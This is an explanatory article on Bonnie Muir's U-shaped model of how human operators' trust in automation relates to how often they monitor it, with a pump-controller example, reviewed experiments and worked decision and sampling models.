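# Muir's U-shaped model of trust and monitoring in the supervision of automation

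## Supervising automation: what trust and monitoring mean

Bonnie Muir proposed the U-shaped model in 1994 in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Muir argued that people who supervise an automatic system rarely check it when they highly trust or highly distrust it. They check it most when their trust is in between, because they are then least certain what it will do. Two rival views are that checking falls steadily as trust rises, and that trust is a poor guide to how much anyone checks.

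### An operator and a pump

An operator in a processing plant might supervise a pump run by an automatic controller. The operator enters a flow rate, the controller adjusts the pump's speed to maintain it, and a gauge shows the actual flow. The operator has other work to do in the same room, and at any moment can leave the pump alone, look at the gauge, or switch off the controller and set the speed by hand. Participants in Muir's experiments were in much the same position, working with a simulated pasteurizer.

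The operator's job is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets up, watches and corrects a process that a machine otherwise runs. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directions, leaves the details to them and receives summaries. They divide the work into five steps. The operator plans (for example, decides what the flow should be), instructs the controller, monitors it, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the experience. Monitoring repeats at very short intervals, intervention less often, and the lessons feed back into planning only over a long period.

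Monitoring means looking at or checking what the automation is doing, and researchers measure it by how often or how long a person looks. Use means leaving the task to the automation instead of doing it by hand. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 review set much of the field's vocabulary, treat use as voluntary, meaning that the operator chooses to switch the automation on or off. This assumes that the operator can turn the controller off and do the job manually, which not every supervisor can do. A night guard who watches a bank of automatic alarms, for example, cannot take over the alarms' work as the operator can take over the pump.

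Using the controller and watching it are separate decisions. In the first week with new equipment, a careful operator may leave the pump on automatic and check the gauge every minute. A year later, the same operator may leave it on automatic and not look at the gauge all afternoon. A log of when the controller was on would be identical for the two days. If the operator stops using the controller, looking at the gauge becomes part of controlling the pump by hand, and there is no automatic control left to check.

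Muir and Neville Moray treated use and monitoring separately when they tested Muir's ideas. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) they reported that people used automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also separated the two behaviours when averaging correlations from earlier experiments. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The average correlation was 0.15 between trust and use, which for Patton includes agreeing with an automated adviser, and −0.31 between trust and monitoring through eye movements. The second average rests on little data: three correlations from two experiments, one of them with six participants. Still, the signs differ, so the two correlations would partly cancel out in an analysis that combined the behaviours.

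### Trust, distrust and calibration

Most researchers in the field quote the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. The conditions matter because if the pump could not fail, or if nobody would mind a failure, the operator would have no occasion to trust it or to withhold trust. Muir's own definition is more elaborate and combines several expectations about how a machine will behave. Both definitions treat trust as a person's expectation that the automation will do its job, which is enough for most purposes here.

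Lee and See define trust as an attitude, as distinct from a behaviour. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may believe that the controller has worked well, trust it, and intend to use it, but still run the pump by hand because switching over takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See conclude that trust guides what people do with automation but does not completely determine it. The same is true of its effect on monitoring. Parasuraman and Riley list several other influences on monitoring, including the operator's workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuous its status indicators are. With a large red light to signal trouble with the pump, an operator would check the gauge much less often, whatever they thought of the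 controller.

The word "distrust" has two uses. In the argument over Muir's model, it means a firm expectation that the automation will fail. An operator who has seen the controller flood the tank every day this week distrusts it in this sense. A new operator who has never seen it run has no settled opinion rather than distrust, and on Muir's argument this should lead to a great deal of checking. For Lee and See, distrust is any trust that falls short of what the automation can do. Suppose the controller holds the flow correctly on 95 days out of 100 and the operator expects it to manage about 60. Lee and See would call this distrust, although the operator expects the controller to work more often than not.

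Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual reliability. Trust that exceeds the automation's abilities is overtrust, and it can lead to misuse, where people rely on automation they should have corrected or switched off. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Trust that falls short of the automation's abilities can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

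Trust can be well or poorly calibrated whether it is high or low. An operator who firmly expects a broken controller to fail is well calibrated, and so is one who completely trusts an excellent controller. The U-shaped model describes how much people monitor at each level of trust, whether or not that level is deserved, so it is not a claim about good or bad judgment.

### Why engineers became interested in trust

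Social psychologists had studied trust long before the engineer Thomas Sheridan applied the idea to machines in the 1970s and 1980s. As Lee and See recount, Sheridan argued that trust might govern relations between people and automation as it does relations between people. He made this argument because operators in power plants and aircraft, who had once controlled a process by hand, now oversaw a computer that controlled it. Because such a system acts partly on its own and is too complex for one person to follow in full, its supervisor has to decide what to check and what to take for granted.

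In February 1983, nine specialists, chaired by Sheridan, met in Sarasota, Florida, to discuss research on this kind of work. The report of the meeting, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, has a short passage on trust. According to the passage, an operator who does not trust the system may spend much extra time checking what its lower levels are doing, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task by hand. It adds that what matters is how trustworthy the system seems to the operator, not how trustworthy it is, and calls for a theory of trust in supervisory control.

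The passage already describes the two behaviors at issue in the later dispute. As trust in the pump controller falls, the operator first checks it more and then gives up on it. The 1984 report did not address how much an operator would monitor automation after giving up on it, and it had no data on the question.

### Measuring trust and monitoring

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they mostly ask participants to rate it on a numbered scale, with either a single question or a questionnaire. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, group the methods for measuring trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals, and point out the weaknesses of ratings. A rating reduces a complicated attitude to one number, and infrequent ratings can miss how trust changes as a person gains experience.

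Trust ratings also may not show how certain a person is about the automation, which matters for Muir's model. When the lowest point on the scale reads "not at all", a person who is sure that the pump will fail may choose it, and so may a person who has no grounds yet for trusting it. Similarly, one operator may give a middling rating after long experience of a controller that fails every second day, while another gives the same rating out of ignorance.

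Monitoring is easier to record. In some experiments participants have to click or press a key to see what the automation is doing, and the computer counts the requests. In others a camera or a pair of special glasses tracks their eyes. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) defines a glance as a fixation of the eyes for 120 milliseconds or longer. The experimenters used glances to calculate the proportion of time that drivers spent looking at the road and the rate at which they switched their gaze between the road and everything else. The proportion differed significantly among the three groups of drivers but the switching rate did not, so measures of how long and how often people look can give different results for the same people.

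The effort a check takes also seems to matter. In one of the experiments that Patton reviewed, participants could open additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and those who trusted the automation more opened it more often (a correlation of 0.35). Patton treated that result separately from the eye-movement studies, reasoning that choosing to open and digest new information is much more work than glancing at a display.

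The 2019 driving experiment treated drivers' gaze as a behavioural measure of trust, and Patton notes that eye-tracking researchers commonly assume that more monitoring indicates less trust. The assumption may be right, but a study that makes it cannot help establish how trust and monitoring are related, because that requires measuring the two independently.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust, monitoring and use. Forty people sat in a driving simulator while an automated system drove along a motorway. They could watch videos on a tablet but had to remain ready to take control. Eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes, a voice asked them to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The simulator counted how often they switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided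 their looking time between the video and the driving. The first drive was calm. In the second, it rained heavily, the car occasionally swerved slightly, and the participants believed that part of their pay depended on how they drove.

Average trust fell from 5.72 in the calm drive to 3.77 in the risky one. Drivers took over by hand an average of 3.32 times, up from 1.32, and the share of their looking time spent on the video dropped from 42 to 27 percent, so they watched the driving more. All three measures changed as expected. But the rain and the money may have led people to watch the road regardless of their trust, and everyone did the calm drive first. Trust and monitoring changed together, but the experiment does not establish whether one caused the other.

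### Three possible patterns

The three views differ on how monitoring changes as trust rises from zero to its maximum. Muir held that monitoring peaks in the middle. On the second view, the inverse relationship, it falls steadily. On the third, it follows no reliable pattern, so of two operators with the same trust in the pump, one might check the gauge twice an hour and the other twenty times, for reasons unrelated to trust.

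This table uses invented figures to compare the first two patterns. A rating of 0 means the operator is sure the controller will fail, and 100 means the operator is sure it will work. Each check of the gauge takes one minute.

| Trust rating | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per hour, U-shaped model | 2 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Minutes per hour unwatched, U-shaped model | 58 | 53 | 48 | 53 | 58 |
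| Checks per hour, inverse relationship | 22 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

With trust on the horizontal axis and monitoring on the vertical axis, the first row gives a curve that rises to a peak at a trust of 50 and then falls. This is an upside-down U, so the name "U-shaped model" can mislead readers who expect a dip in the middle. Plotting the time the pump goes unwatched, as in the second row, gives an upright U. The name refers to a curve that changes direction once, so that the two extremes of trust resemble each other more than either resembles the middle. In the debate, monitoring is normally plotted on the vertical axis, so Muir's curve peaks at intermediate trust.

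The third row is the same as the first from 50 upwards. Between moderate and complete trust, Muir's model and the inverse relationship both predict that people who trust more will check less. They differ only below the middle of the scale. The results from the driving simulator fall almost wholly in the range where the two views agree. Average trust in the risky drive was 3.77, just under the scale's midpoint of 4, so both views predict a rise in monitoring.

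## Muir's view: people watch most closely when trust is intermediate

Muir expected people to monitor a machine most closely when their trust in it was intermediate, because she treated trust as an expectation about what the machine will do. People can be sure or unsure of such an expectation, whether they expect the machine to work well or badly. She developed this account in two papers, published in 1987 and 1994.

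### Two theories of trust between people

The 1987 paper concerned expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a problem, such as by suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, explains that trust matters because the program supplies knowledge that the user lacks, so the user usually cannot judge whether its advice is right. According to Muir, people who have to work with a system they distrust often go to extremes to avoid using it, and people who trust a system too much give it tasks they should have kept. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, credit Muir's paper with the idea of calibrated trust.

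Muir built her account from two theories of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1983 that people who trust each other hold three expectations. The first is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. In Drzakowski's examples, gravity will still work tomorrow and "hello" will still be a greeting. The second is technical competence, which patients expect of a surgeon. The third is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that people with special knowledge or power will put others' interests before their own, as voters hope politicians will.

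Fiduciary responsibility is hard to apply to machines because a machine such as a pump controller has no interests of its own to set aside. Drzakowski describes two solutions. In 1987 Muir counted a machine as responsible to the extent that it explains how it works and why it needs particular information. In the 1996 experiments, responsibility meant the designers' responsibility to supply the best product they can. Muir also expanded the idea of competence. According to Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, she combined Barber's version with the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skill, rules and knowledge. On this view, a competent pump controller would hold a steady speed (skill), slow down when the tank is nearly full (a rule) and cope sensibly with a broken sensor (knowledge).

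The other theory came from the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who studied close relationships. In 1985 they described three bases for trusting a partner. Predictability, the most concrete, means that the partner has behaved the same way in the same circumstances. Dependability is a judgment of the partner's character rather than of particular acts. Faith is confidence that the partner will behave well in situations that have never come up, so past evidence cannot fully support it. The three usually develop in that order, and each depends somewhat on the ones before, since few people would call an unpredictable partner dependable.

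Muir combined the two theories in a table, which Lee reproduces, with Barber's expectations as rows and the bases from Rempel and colleagues as columns. Persistence takes up three rows (physical, biological and moral), so the table has fifteen cells. Each cell contains a short statement about a person or machine, "j". For competence, the statements are that j's behaviour is predictable, j has a dependable nature, and j will continue to be dependable. For the pump controller, three of the rows might read as follows.

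| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (physical) | Turning the pump faster has always moved more liquid | Liquids obey fixed laws | The same laws will hold next year |
| Technical competence | The controller has held the flow on every batch this month | It is a sound piece of equipment | It will hold the flow with a product it has never run |
| Fiduciary responsibility | It has sounded the alarm every time the flow drifted | Its designers built it to warn the operator | It will give warning of a fault that nobody has foreseen |

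Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow as it does between partners, from predictability through dependability to faith. In the 1996 experiments, the order was reversed. Ratings of faith best predicted overall trust at first, then ratings of dependability, and finally ratings of predictability. Lee rebuilt the simulated pasteurizer and repeated the experiment with twelve male students. In this and two further experiments, one in a driving simulator, dependability was generally the best predictor from the start. The order of the three bases therefore remains unsettled, which affects what Muir's view implies about newcomers.

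### Trust as a sum of expectations

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition of trust from Muir's 1994 paper. Muir defines trust as the expectation, held by one member of a system (i), that the natural and moral orders will persist and that another member (j) will perform competently and meet its fiduciary responsibilities. The definition adds that trust is "related to, but is not necessarily isomorphic with, objective measures of these properties", so an operator's expectation may not match how good the controller really is.

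The review also gives the definition as a formula:

T = E(P) + E(TCP) + E(FR)

T is i's trust in j, E is i's expectation, P is persistence, TCP is technically competent performance and FR is fiduciary responsibility. If an operator scores each expectation from 0 to 10, trust can range from 0 to 30. Scores of 10 for persistence, 8 for competence and 6 for responsibility give a trust of 24.

Simple addition has odd results. Another operator is certain that the pump will obey the laws of physics (10), is certain that the controller cannot hold the flow (0), and has no strong view on whether it would sound an alarm (5). The total is 15, exactly the middle of the range, for a controller that the operator fully expects to fail. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues observe that the three expectations may not matter equally and that a multiplicative formula might be more accurate. Muir herself proposed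 a more flexible version. With P, C and R now standing for the three expectations, it is:

T = B0 + B1·P + B2·C + B3·R + B4·P·C + B5·P·R + B6·C·R + B7·P·C·R

The Bs are weights that a researcher would estimate from data. B1 to B3 set how much each expectation matters on its own, and the remaining terms let one expectation change the effect of another. If B7 were the only weight above zero, trust would be proportional to the product of the three expectations, and the second operator's trust would fall from 15 to 0.

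The U-shaped model connects intermediate trust with uncertainty about what the machine will do. The second operator, however, has intermediate trust under the additive formula but is certain about the flow, and so has little reason to check it. This problem may be small in practice. Drzakowski reports that ratings of competence alone accounted for 81 percent of the variation in overall trust in one of the 1996 experiments, so someone who is sure that a controller is incompetent would probably give it a low rating overall. But Drzakowski also warns that the questions about competence and responsibility were worded almost identically, which would make it hard to tell their effects apart.

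### Why the peak should be in the middle

The definition makes trust an expectation, and the argument about monitoring concerns how firm that expectation is. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, Muir distinguishes trust from confidence. Trust is the basis on which an operator predicts what the machine will do, and confidence is how sure the operator is of that prediction. The operator can test the prediction against what the machine does. In the pump example, the operator predicts whether the controller will hold the flow, then checks the gauge.

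From there one can reconstruct the case for the U-shape. Each look at the gauge takes a minute from other work, and it is worthwhile only if the reading might surprise the operator. An operator who completely trusts the controller expects the gauge to show the correct flow, and one who completely distrusts it expects the wrong flow, so neither learns much by looking. An operator with intermediate trust does not know which reading to expect, and so learns from each look whether to leave the pump alone or step in. This operator should therefore look most often.

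When trust is highest, the operator leaves the controller running and does something else. *Understanding Is Key* describes some evidence for this from a study of railway signallers who supervised an automated system in their normal work. Those who reported a better understanding of the automation, and more faith in it, seemed more content to let it run unmonitored, and they intervened less often. Faith is one of Muir's terms, and her account suggests why it would reduce monitoring. Drzakowski interprets faith in a machine as insensitivity to signs that the machine is unpredictable or undependable, and someone who would disregard such signs has little reason to look for them.

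When trust is lowest, the operator switches the controller off and sets the pump speed by hand, so there is no automation left to monitor. Participants in *Trust in automation. Part II* did the same with automation they distrusted.

An operator with low trust therefore has two reasons to monitor the automation little. Looking at it would teach the operator nothing new, and it is not running. The second reason is much stronger, but it applies only if the operator can take manual control. An operator who is sure that the controller will flood the tank, but cannot turn it off, might well watch the gauge closely to limit the damage.

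The argument is most persuasive when applied to people, which is where Muir's theory of trust began. A manager might have three employees who write reports. One has written excellent reports for years, and the manager sends them out after glancing at the first page. Another has never produced a usable report, so the manager no longer asks for any. The third joined last month and has written one good report and one bad one. The manager reads every line of the third employee's work because it could be good or bad. If the manager's reading time depended only on distrust, most of it would go to the second employee's reports.

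Muir's view also adds a later fall in checking to the account in the report that Sheridan and Hennessy edited, in which a distrustful operator first checks more and then takes over by hand. Suppose an operator whose checking follows Muir's curve starts with complete trust, scored as 100, and checks the controller 2 times an hour. The first failure lowers trust to 75 and raises checking to 7 times an hour, and the second lowers trust to 50 and raises checking to 12. The next two failures lower trust to 25 and then 0, and checking falls back to 7 and then 2 as the operator takes over the work.

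If this is right, mistaken opinions should last longest when trust is very high or very low, because people then rarely see evidence against them. Misplaced trust is still more likely to be discovered than misplaced distrust, because an operator who relies on a faulty controller will find out when the tank floods. Someone who wrongly distrusts the controller has switched it off, and may never learn that the manufacturer has since repaired the fault.

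### A new operator

Muir's view implies that people who have just begun to work with a machine will check it less as experience makes their opinion of it firmer, whether that opinion is good or bad.

For example, two new operators might run different pumps, one with an excellent controller and the other with a terrible one. Both start with a trust of about 50 and look at the gauge 12 times an hour. After a month, the first operator's trust is close to 100 and the second's is close to 0. On Muir's view, both now look about twice an hour. If monitoring instead falls as trust rises, the first operator looks less than before and the second looks more, so only the second operator's behavior distinguishes the two views.

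Experiments in which trust only rises cannot distinguish Muir's model from an inverse relationship, in which people monitor less as they trust more. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with help from an automated signal that was 70 percent reliable. Over three sessions, participants' trust in the signal's performance rose, and they looked at the monitoring task less. Muir would expect this of newcomers who are forming a favourable opinion of the automation, but the inverse relationship predicts it too. Participants may also have looked less because they had become practised or bored.

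Sato and colleagues also found that participants' trust in the signal's performance grew, but their trust in how it worked and in its purpose did not change. Lee matches performance with predictability in Muir's scheme, and purpose with faith. On that reading, experience strengthened the most concrete kind of trust but did not change participants' faith in the signal.

The implication for newcomers also assumes that they begin without a firm expectation, and some may not. Ratings of faith best predicted early trust in the 1996 experiments, so people's first opinions probably rest on something other than what they have seen the machine do, and they could still be strong. Lee cites earlier work in which people expected automation to be perfect before they had used it and were then inclined to abandon it when it proved imperfect. A newcomer like this would start near the top of the trust scale,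 check very little, and begin to check often only after the first failure. This is consistent with the U-shaped model, which concerns the level of trust and not the length of experience. But researchers cannot assume that new operators have intermediate trust and have to ask them.

### What the claim leaves open

Muir's argument implies that monitoring peaks somewhere between complete trust and complete distrust, but not necessarily at the midpoint of the trust scale. A midpoint rating may not reflect the same expectation in every operator, since two operators can give the same rating for different reasons.

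The consequences of failure could also move the peak. If a flood would ruin a day's production, an operator who expects the controller to fail only once in fifty days may still watch the gauge constantly, so the peak would come at a high level of trust. If a flood would only mean mopping the floor, the same operator might not start checking until failures were common. The ease of manual control matters too. An operator who can take over with one switch will probably give up on the controller sooner than one who has to walk across the plant to a valve.

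Whether data support Muir's model depends on where monitoring peaks. In the driving simulator experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, average trust in the risky drive was just below the middle of the seven-point scale. If monitoring peaks at 5, some of those drivers were already below the peak, and Muir's model would predict that they would watch less if they lost more trust. If it peaks at 2, almost all of them were above the peak, where Muir's model and the inverse relationship both predict that monitoring rises as trust falls. A researcher who chooses the peak after seeing the data can fit the model even to a steady decline in monitoring as trust rises, by placing the peak just below the lowest trust in the sample. For a fair test, the researcher would have to specify the peak beforehand or make sure that some participants firmly expect the automation to fail.

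The height of the peak is also an open question. Operators might check the automation 2 times an hour when trust is very low or very high and 12 times when it is intermediate, or the rise might be only from 4 to 5. A small experiment would probably show a difference of ten checks an hour, but a difference of one would be lost among the other influences on monitoring. Trust would then be a poor guide to monitoring in practice, even if the curve had the shape that Muir described.

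Finally, the claim could describe one person over time or differences between people. In the first sense, an operator checks more and then less as their trust in the controller falls. In the second, operators with intermediate trust check more than colleagues with higher or lower trust. Muir's reasoning concerns what a person can learn by looking, which suggests the first sense, but many studies compare people. *Understanding Is Key*, for example, compared signallers who intervened often with those who rarely did.

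The two versions can give different results in the same control room. Suppose an anxious operator has a trust of 40 and checks the gauge 20 times an hour, while a relaxed colleague has a trust of 80 and checks 5 times. A researcher comparing them would conclude that people who trust less check more. But temperament might lead the anxious operator to check almost everything often. If the controller then began to fail every day, this operator might switch it off within a week and hardly look at it again, as Muir would predict. The researcher would see this only by following the same operator until their trust collapsed.

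## When checking pays: a worked model of the uncertainty argument

Muir argued in words that people have most reason to look at a machine when they are least sure what it will do. A small decision model, which is a reconstruction of the argument and not Muir's own, can show when that conclusion follows. It calculates what an operator would gain by checking, but real operators may behave differently.

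### Three options and their costs

Suppose the pump controller runs one batch at a time. Before each batch, the operator can rely on the controller without looking, let it run and check the gauge, or set the pump by hand. Four quantities determine which option is cheapest:

- p, the chance, in the operator's opinion, that the controller will get the batch right
- c, the cost of a check
- m, the cost of running the batch by hand
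- L, the loss if the controller fails and nobody notices

The first quantity is the operator's belief, which may be wrong. The model uses it to represent trust, from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust).

The expected costs are:

Relying: (1 − p)L

Checking: c + (1 − p)m

Manual control: m

An operator who relies on the controller without checking loses nothing if it works and L if it fails. An operator who checks loses c every time, plus m for doing the batch by hand if the gauge shows a failure. In this model, a check always reveals a failure in time and manual control never fails.

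Checking costs less than manual control when c + (1 − p)m < m, which simplifies to p > c/m. It costs less than relying on the automation when c + (1 − p)m < (1 − p)L, which simplifies to p < 1 − c/(L − m). Checking is therefore the best option when p lies between c/m and 1 − c/(L − m).

For example, a check might take 1 minute, doing a batch by hand 5 minutes, and cleaning up after a flood 25 minutes. The limits are then 1/5 = 0.2 and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The table shows how many minutes each option takes, and the last column shows how much time checking saves compared with the faster of the other two.

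| p | Relying | Checking | Manual control | Saving from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5 | −0.6 |

At p = 0.1 the operator should run the pump by hand, at p = 0.5 check the gauge, and at p = 0.98 leave the controller alone, which is the pattern Muir described.

Strictly, the model gives a plateau, because checking is the best choice on every batch between the two limits. It gives a peak if people check more often when they have more to gain from checking. The peak is at p = 0.8 rather than 0.5, because a flood costs five times as much as running a batch by hand. In general, it is at 1 − m/L, where relying on the automation and manual control have the same expected cost.

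The band depends on the times assumed. If a flood wasted 500 minutes, the upper limit would rise to 0.998, and an operator who expected one failure in fifty batches should still check every batch. If it wasted only 8 minutes, the operator should stop checking once p rose above 0.67. The lower limit depends on how long a check takes compared with doing the job by hand, and the flood does not affect it. If manual control took 2 minutes instead of 5, the operator should switch to it once p fell below 0.5.

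The band disappears if a check takes 4 minutes or more, and it covers almost the whole scale if a check takes almost no time. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, ran an experiment close to the second case. Sixty students tracked a moving box with a mouse to collect simulated minerals, at 3 per second. They could also click over to a hidden window to see whether a cart was full, and they earned 100 minerals if they responded to a full cart in time. An automated tone signaled when to look. It sounded for between 67 and 91 percent of the full carts, depending on the group, and the versions that detected more full carts also gave more false alarms.

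The groups did not differ significantly in how often they looked without a tone, and on average participants responded to 97 percent of the tones. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the automation's errors because looking had no tangible penalty. A two-second look would have lost a participant about 6 minerals. The researchers did not measure trust, and they caution against reading much into null results, but the result is what one would expect from the model when c is tiny.

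### Taking away manual control

Suppose that the operator cannot switch the controller off in advance, but can still correct a failed batch in 5 minutes after seeing it on the gauge. The only options left are relying and checking. The lower limit disappears, and checking loses less time on average than relying at every p below 0.95.

| p | Saving from checking, with manual control | Saving from checking, without manual control |
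|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.98 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The second column rises and then falls as trust grows, while the third only falls, which is the inverse relationship. The columns, like the two views, differ only at the lower levels of trust. The same operator, with unchanged beliefs and unchanged costs for a check and a flood, should follow Muir's curve in a plant where the controller has an off switch and the inverse relationship in a plant where it does not.

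An operator who is certain that the controller will fail still needs to check it, because correcting the fault requires knowing details such as when the failure will happen or which valve will stick. Correcting the fault without looking would amount to manual control. At the other extreme, an operator who can neither switch the controller off nor correct its failures gains nothing from checking at any level of trust, because a check adds c to the cost and prevents no loss.

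The fall in checking at low trust is also sensitive to the assumed times. At p = 0, manual control takes 5 minutes and checking then correcting takes 6, so an operator who keeps checking a controller that always fails loses only one minute per batch. If running a batch by hand took 6 minutes and correcting a failed one still took 5, the lower limit would again be 0 and checking would be worthwhile at every p up to 0.95. Muir's shape therefore requires manual control to be not only possible but also quicker than checking and then correcting.

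Without manual control, uncertainty does not explain the checking. The operator at p = 0.1 is fairly sure what the gauge will show, yet has the most to gain from looking because the expected loss is largest there. Uncertainty makes a check valuable only when the reading could change what the operator does next, as it can when an operator who doesn't check must choose between leaving the pump alone and running it by hand.

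### Two kinds of uncertainty

An operator may be unsure for two reasons whether the next batch will come out right. The first is outcome uncertainty. An operator who knows that the controller gets exactly half its batches right still cannot tell whether the next will be one of them. For a known success rate p, the usual measure of outcome uncertainty is the variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The second reason is reliability uncertainty, which is not knowing the success rate.

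A Beta distribution over the rates from 0 to 1 can represent an operator's opinion about the success rate. Its two parameters, α and β, work roughly like counts of successes and failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β), and the variance of the opinion is αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). A newcomer who thinks every success rate equally likely has a Beta(1,1) opinion, and a veteran who has seen about fifty successes and fifty failures has one close to Beta(50,50).

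| | Newcomer, Beta(1,1) | Veteran, Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the opinion | 0.083 | 0.0025 |
| Expected rate after one more success | 0.67 | 0.505 |
| Expected rate after one more failure | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| Failures in a row needed to fall below 0.2 | 4 | 151 |

A new operator and an experienced one might both choose the middle of a trust scale, the first because they have no opinion yet and the second because they firmly believe the automation deserves moderate trust.

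Some mathematical models of trust don't capture this difference. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Guo and Yang, in which a person's trust follows a Beta distribution. Each success by the automation adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a different amount to β, because bad experiences weigh more heavily than good ones. The model predicted trust ratings better than two earlier models. It uses the mean, α/(α + β), as its prediction, so it would predict the same trust for the newcomer and the veteran.

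For a single batch, the difference doesn't affect the model's decision either, because the expected times depend only on the expected success rate. With the original times, both operators should check, which takes an expected 3.5 minutes against 5 for manual control. The veteran should keep checking every batch as long as the controller fails half the time, even though the veteran's opinion of it is firm.

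Firmness matters when the operator also learns something from a check that is useful for later batches. Suppose the gauge is at the far end of the plant and a check takes 3 minutes. Checking is now the best option only between 0.6 and 0.85. At 0.5, checking takes 5.5 minutes on average, half a minute more than manual control, so for a single batch both operators should work by hand.

But if the newcomer checks once and the controller succeeds, the expected rate rises to 0.67. Checking then takes about 4.7 minutes a batch, a third of a minute less than manual control. Because the controller succeeds half the time, the first check saves the newcomer an average of about a sixth of a minute on each later batch, which makes up for the extra half minute it takes if more than three batches remain. For the veteran, a success raises the expected rate only to 0.505, so checking still takes longer than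 manual control and the first check saves no time. Although both have the same level of trust, only the newcomer should check.

Muir's reasoning therefore depends on both kinds of uncertainty, for different conclusions. Outcome uncertainty is greatest near the middle of the trust scale, however long the operator has run the pump, so it can help to explain a peak in checking there. Because experience does not reduce it, it cannot explain why people with firm opinions should check less, or why newcomers should check less as they learn. Those predictions require reliability uncertainty, so an experimenter testing them has to ask participants how sure they are of their trust rating as well as what the rating is.

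### How often a supervisor should look

The decision model treats each batch as a single choice, but many processes run continuously, and the operator has to decide how long to wait between checks. In the 1960s, before anyone had measured trust in automation, John Senders studied this problem by applying a theorem from communications engineering to people watching dials. If the fastest component of a signal repeats W times a second, an observer needs at least 2W readings a second to reconstruct the signal. An operator would need to check a pointer with a W of 0.32 about every 1.6 seconds.

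*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The rate at which they looked at a dial rose almost linearly with W (a correlation of 0.98) and was a little higher than the theory required. In later experiments with six dials, the rate still rose linearly, but much less steeply. The fitted line gives about one look every two seconds for the fastest dial, which is half the required rate, and about three times the required rate for the slowest.

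Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and obtained similar results. Their eye tracker also recorded where each pointer was during each glance, which 1960s equipment could not do. The students looked at a dial depending on its pointer's position and speed, rather than at regular intervals. Moray had reasoned similarly in 1986 that someone who sees a pointer close to its limit will look again sooner than someone who sees it mid-range.

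Senders's dials had no automatic controller to trust or distrust, but his participants' looking still followed a strong pattern. Two operators who trust their controllers equally may therefore check at very different rates because one operator's gauge moves faster.

Later models added factors that Senders left out. In Carbonell's model, an instrument's risk depends on how serious it would be for the instrument to cross a limit and the probability that it has done so since the last look. The observer should look at the instrument with the highest risk. A widely used successor by Wickens and colleagues considers how much an instrument stands out, how much effort it takes to look at it, how often the observer expects it to change, and how much a missed event would matter. The last three correspond roughly to c, 1 − p and L in the decision model. The decision model doesn't include how much an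 instrument stands out, so its result is the same whether or not a gauge has a flashing light.

Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gives a procedure for finding how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the best overall payoff. It uses a form of Bayesian analysis to calculate the expected value of a look beforehand, given everything the look might show. The savings in the tables above come from a very simple calculation of this kind.

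A rough model, much simpler than Sheridan's procedure, also gives a rate of checking for a continuous process. Suppose a working controller has a chance h of failing in any minute, a check takes 1 minute, and each minute of unnoticed failure adds 2 minutes of cleaning. An operator who checks every T minutes spends 1/T minutes per minute on checks. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so cleaning takes about 2 × h × T/2, or hT, minutes per minute. The total time, 1/T + hT, is lowest when T = 1/√h.

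If the controller fails about once in 400 minutes, the operator should look every 20 minutes, or 3 times an hour. At one failure in 100 minutes the best rate is 6 looks an hour, and at one in 25 it is 12. The total loss, 2√h, also rises as the controller gets worse. If running the pump by hand takes up half of the operator's time, manual control becomes better once the controller fails more often than about once in 16 minutes. At that point the best rate drops from 15 looks an hour to zero, because the operator should switch to manual control.

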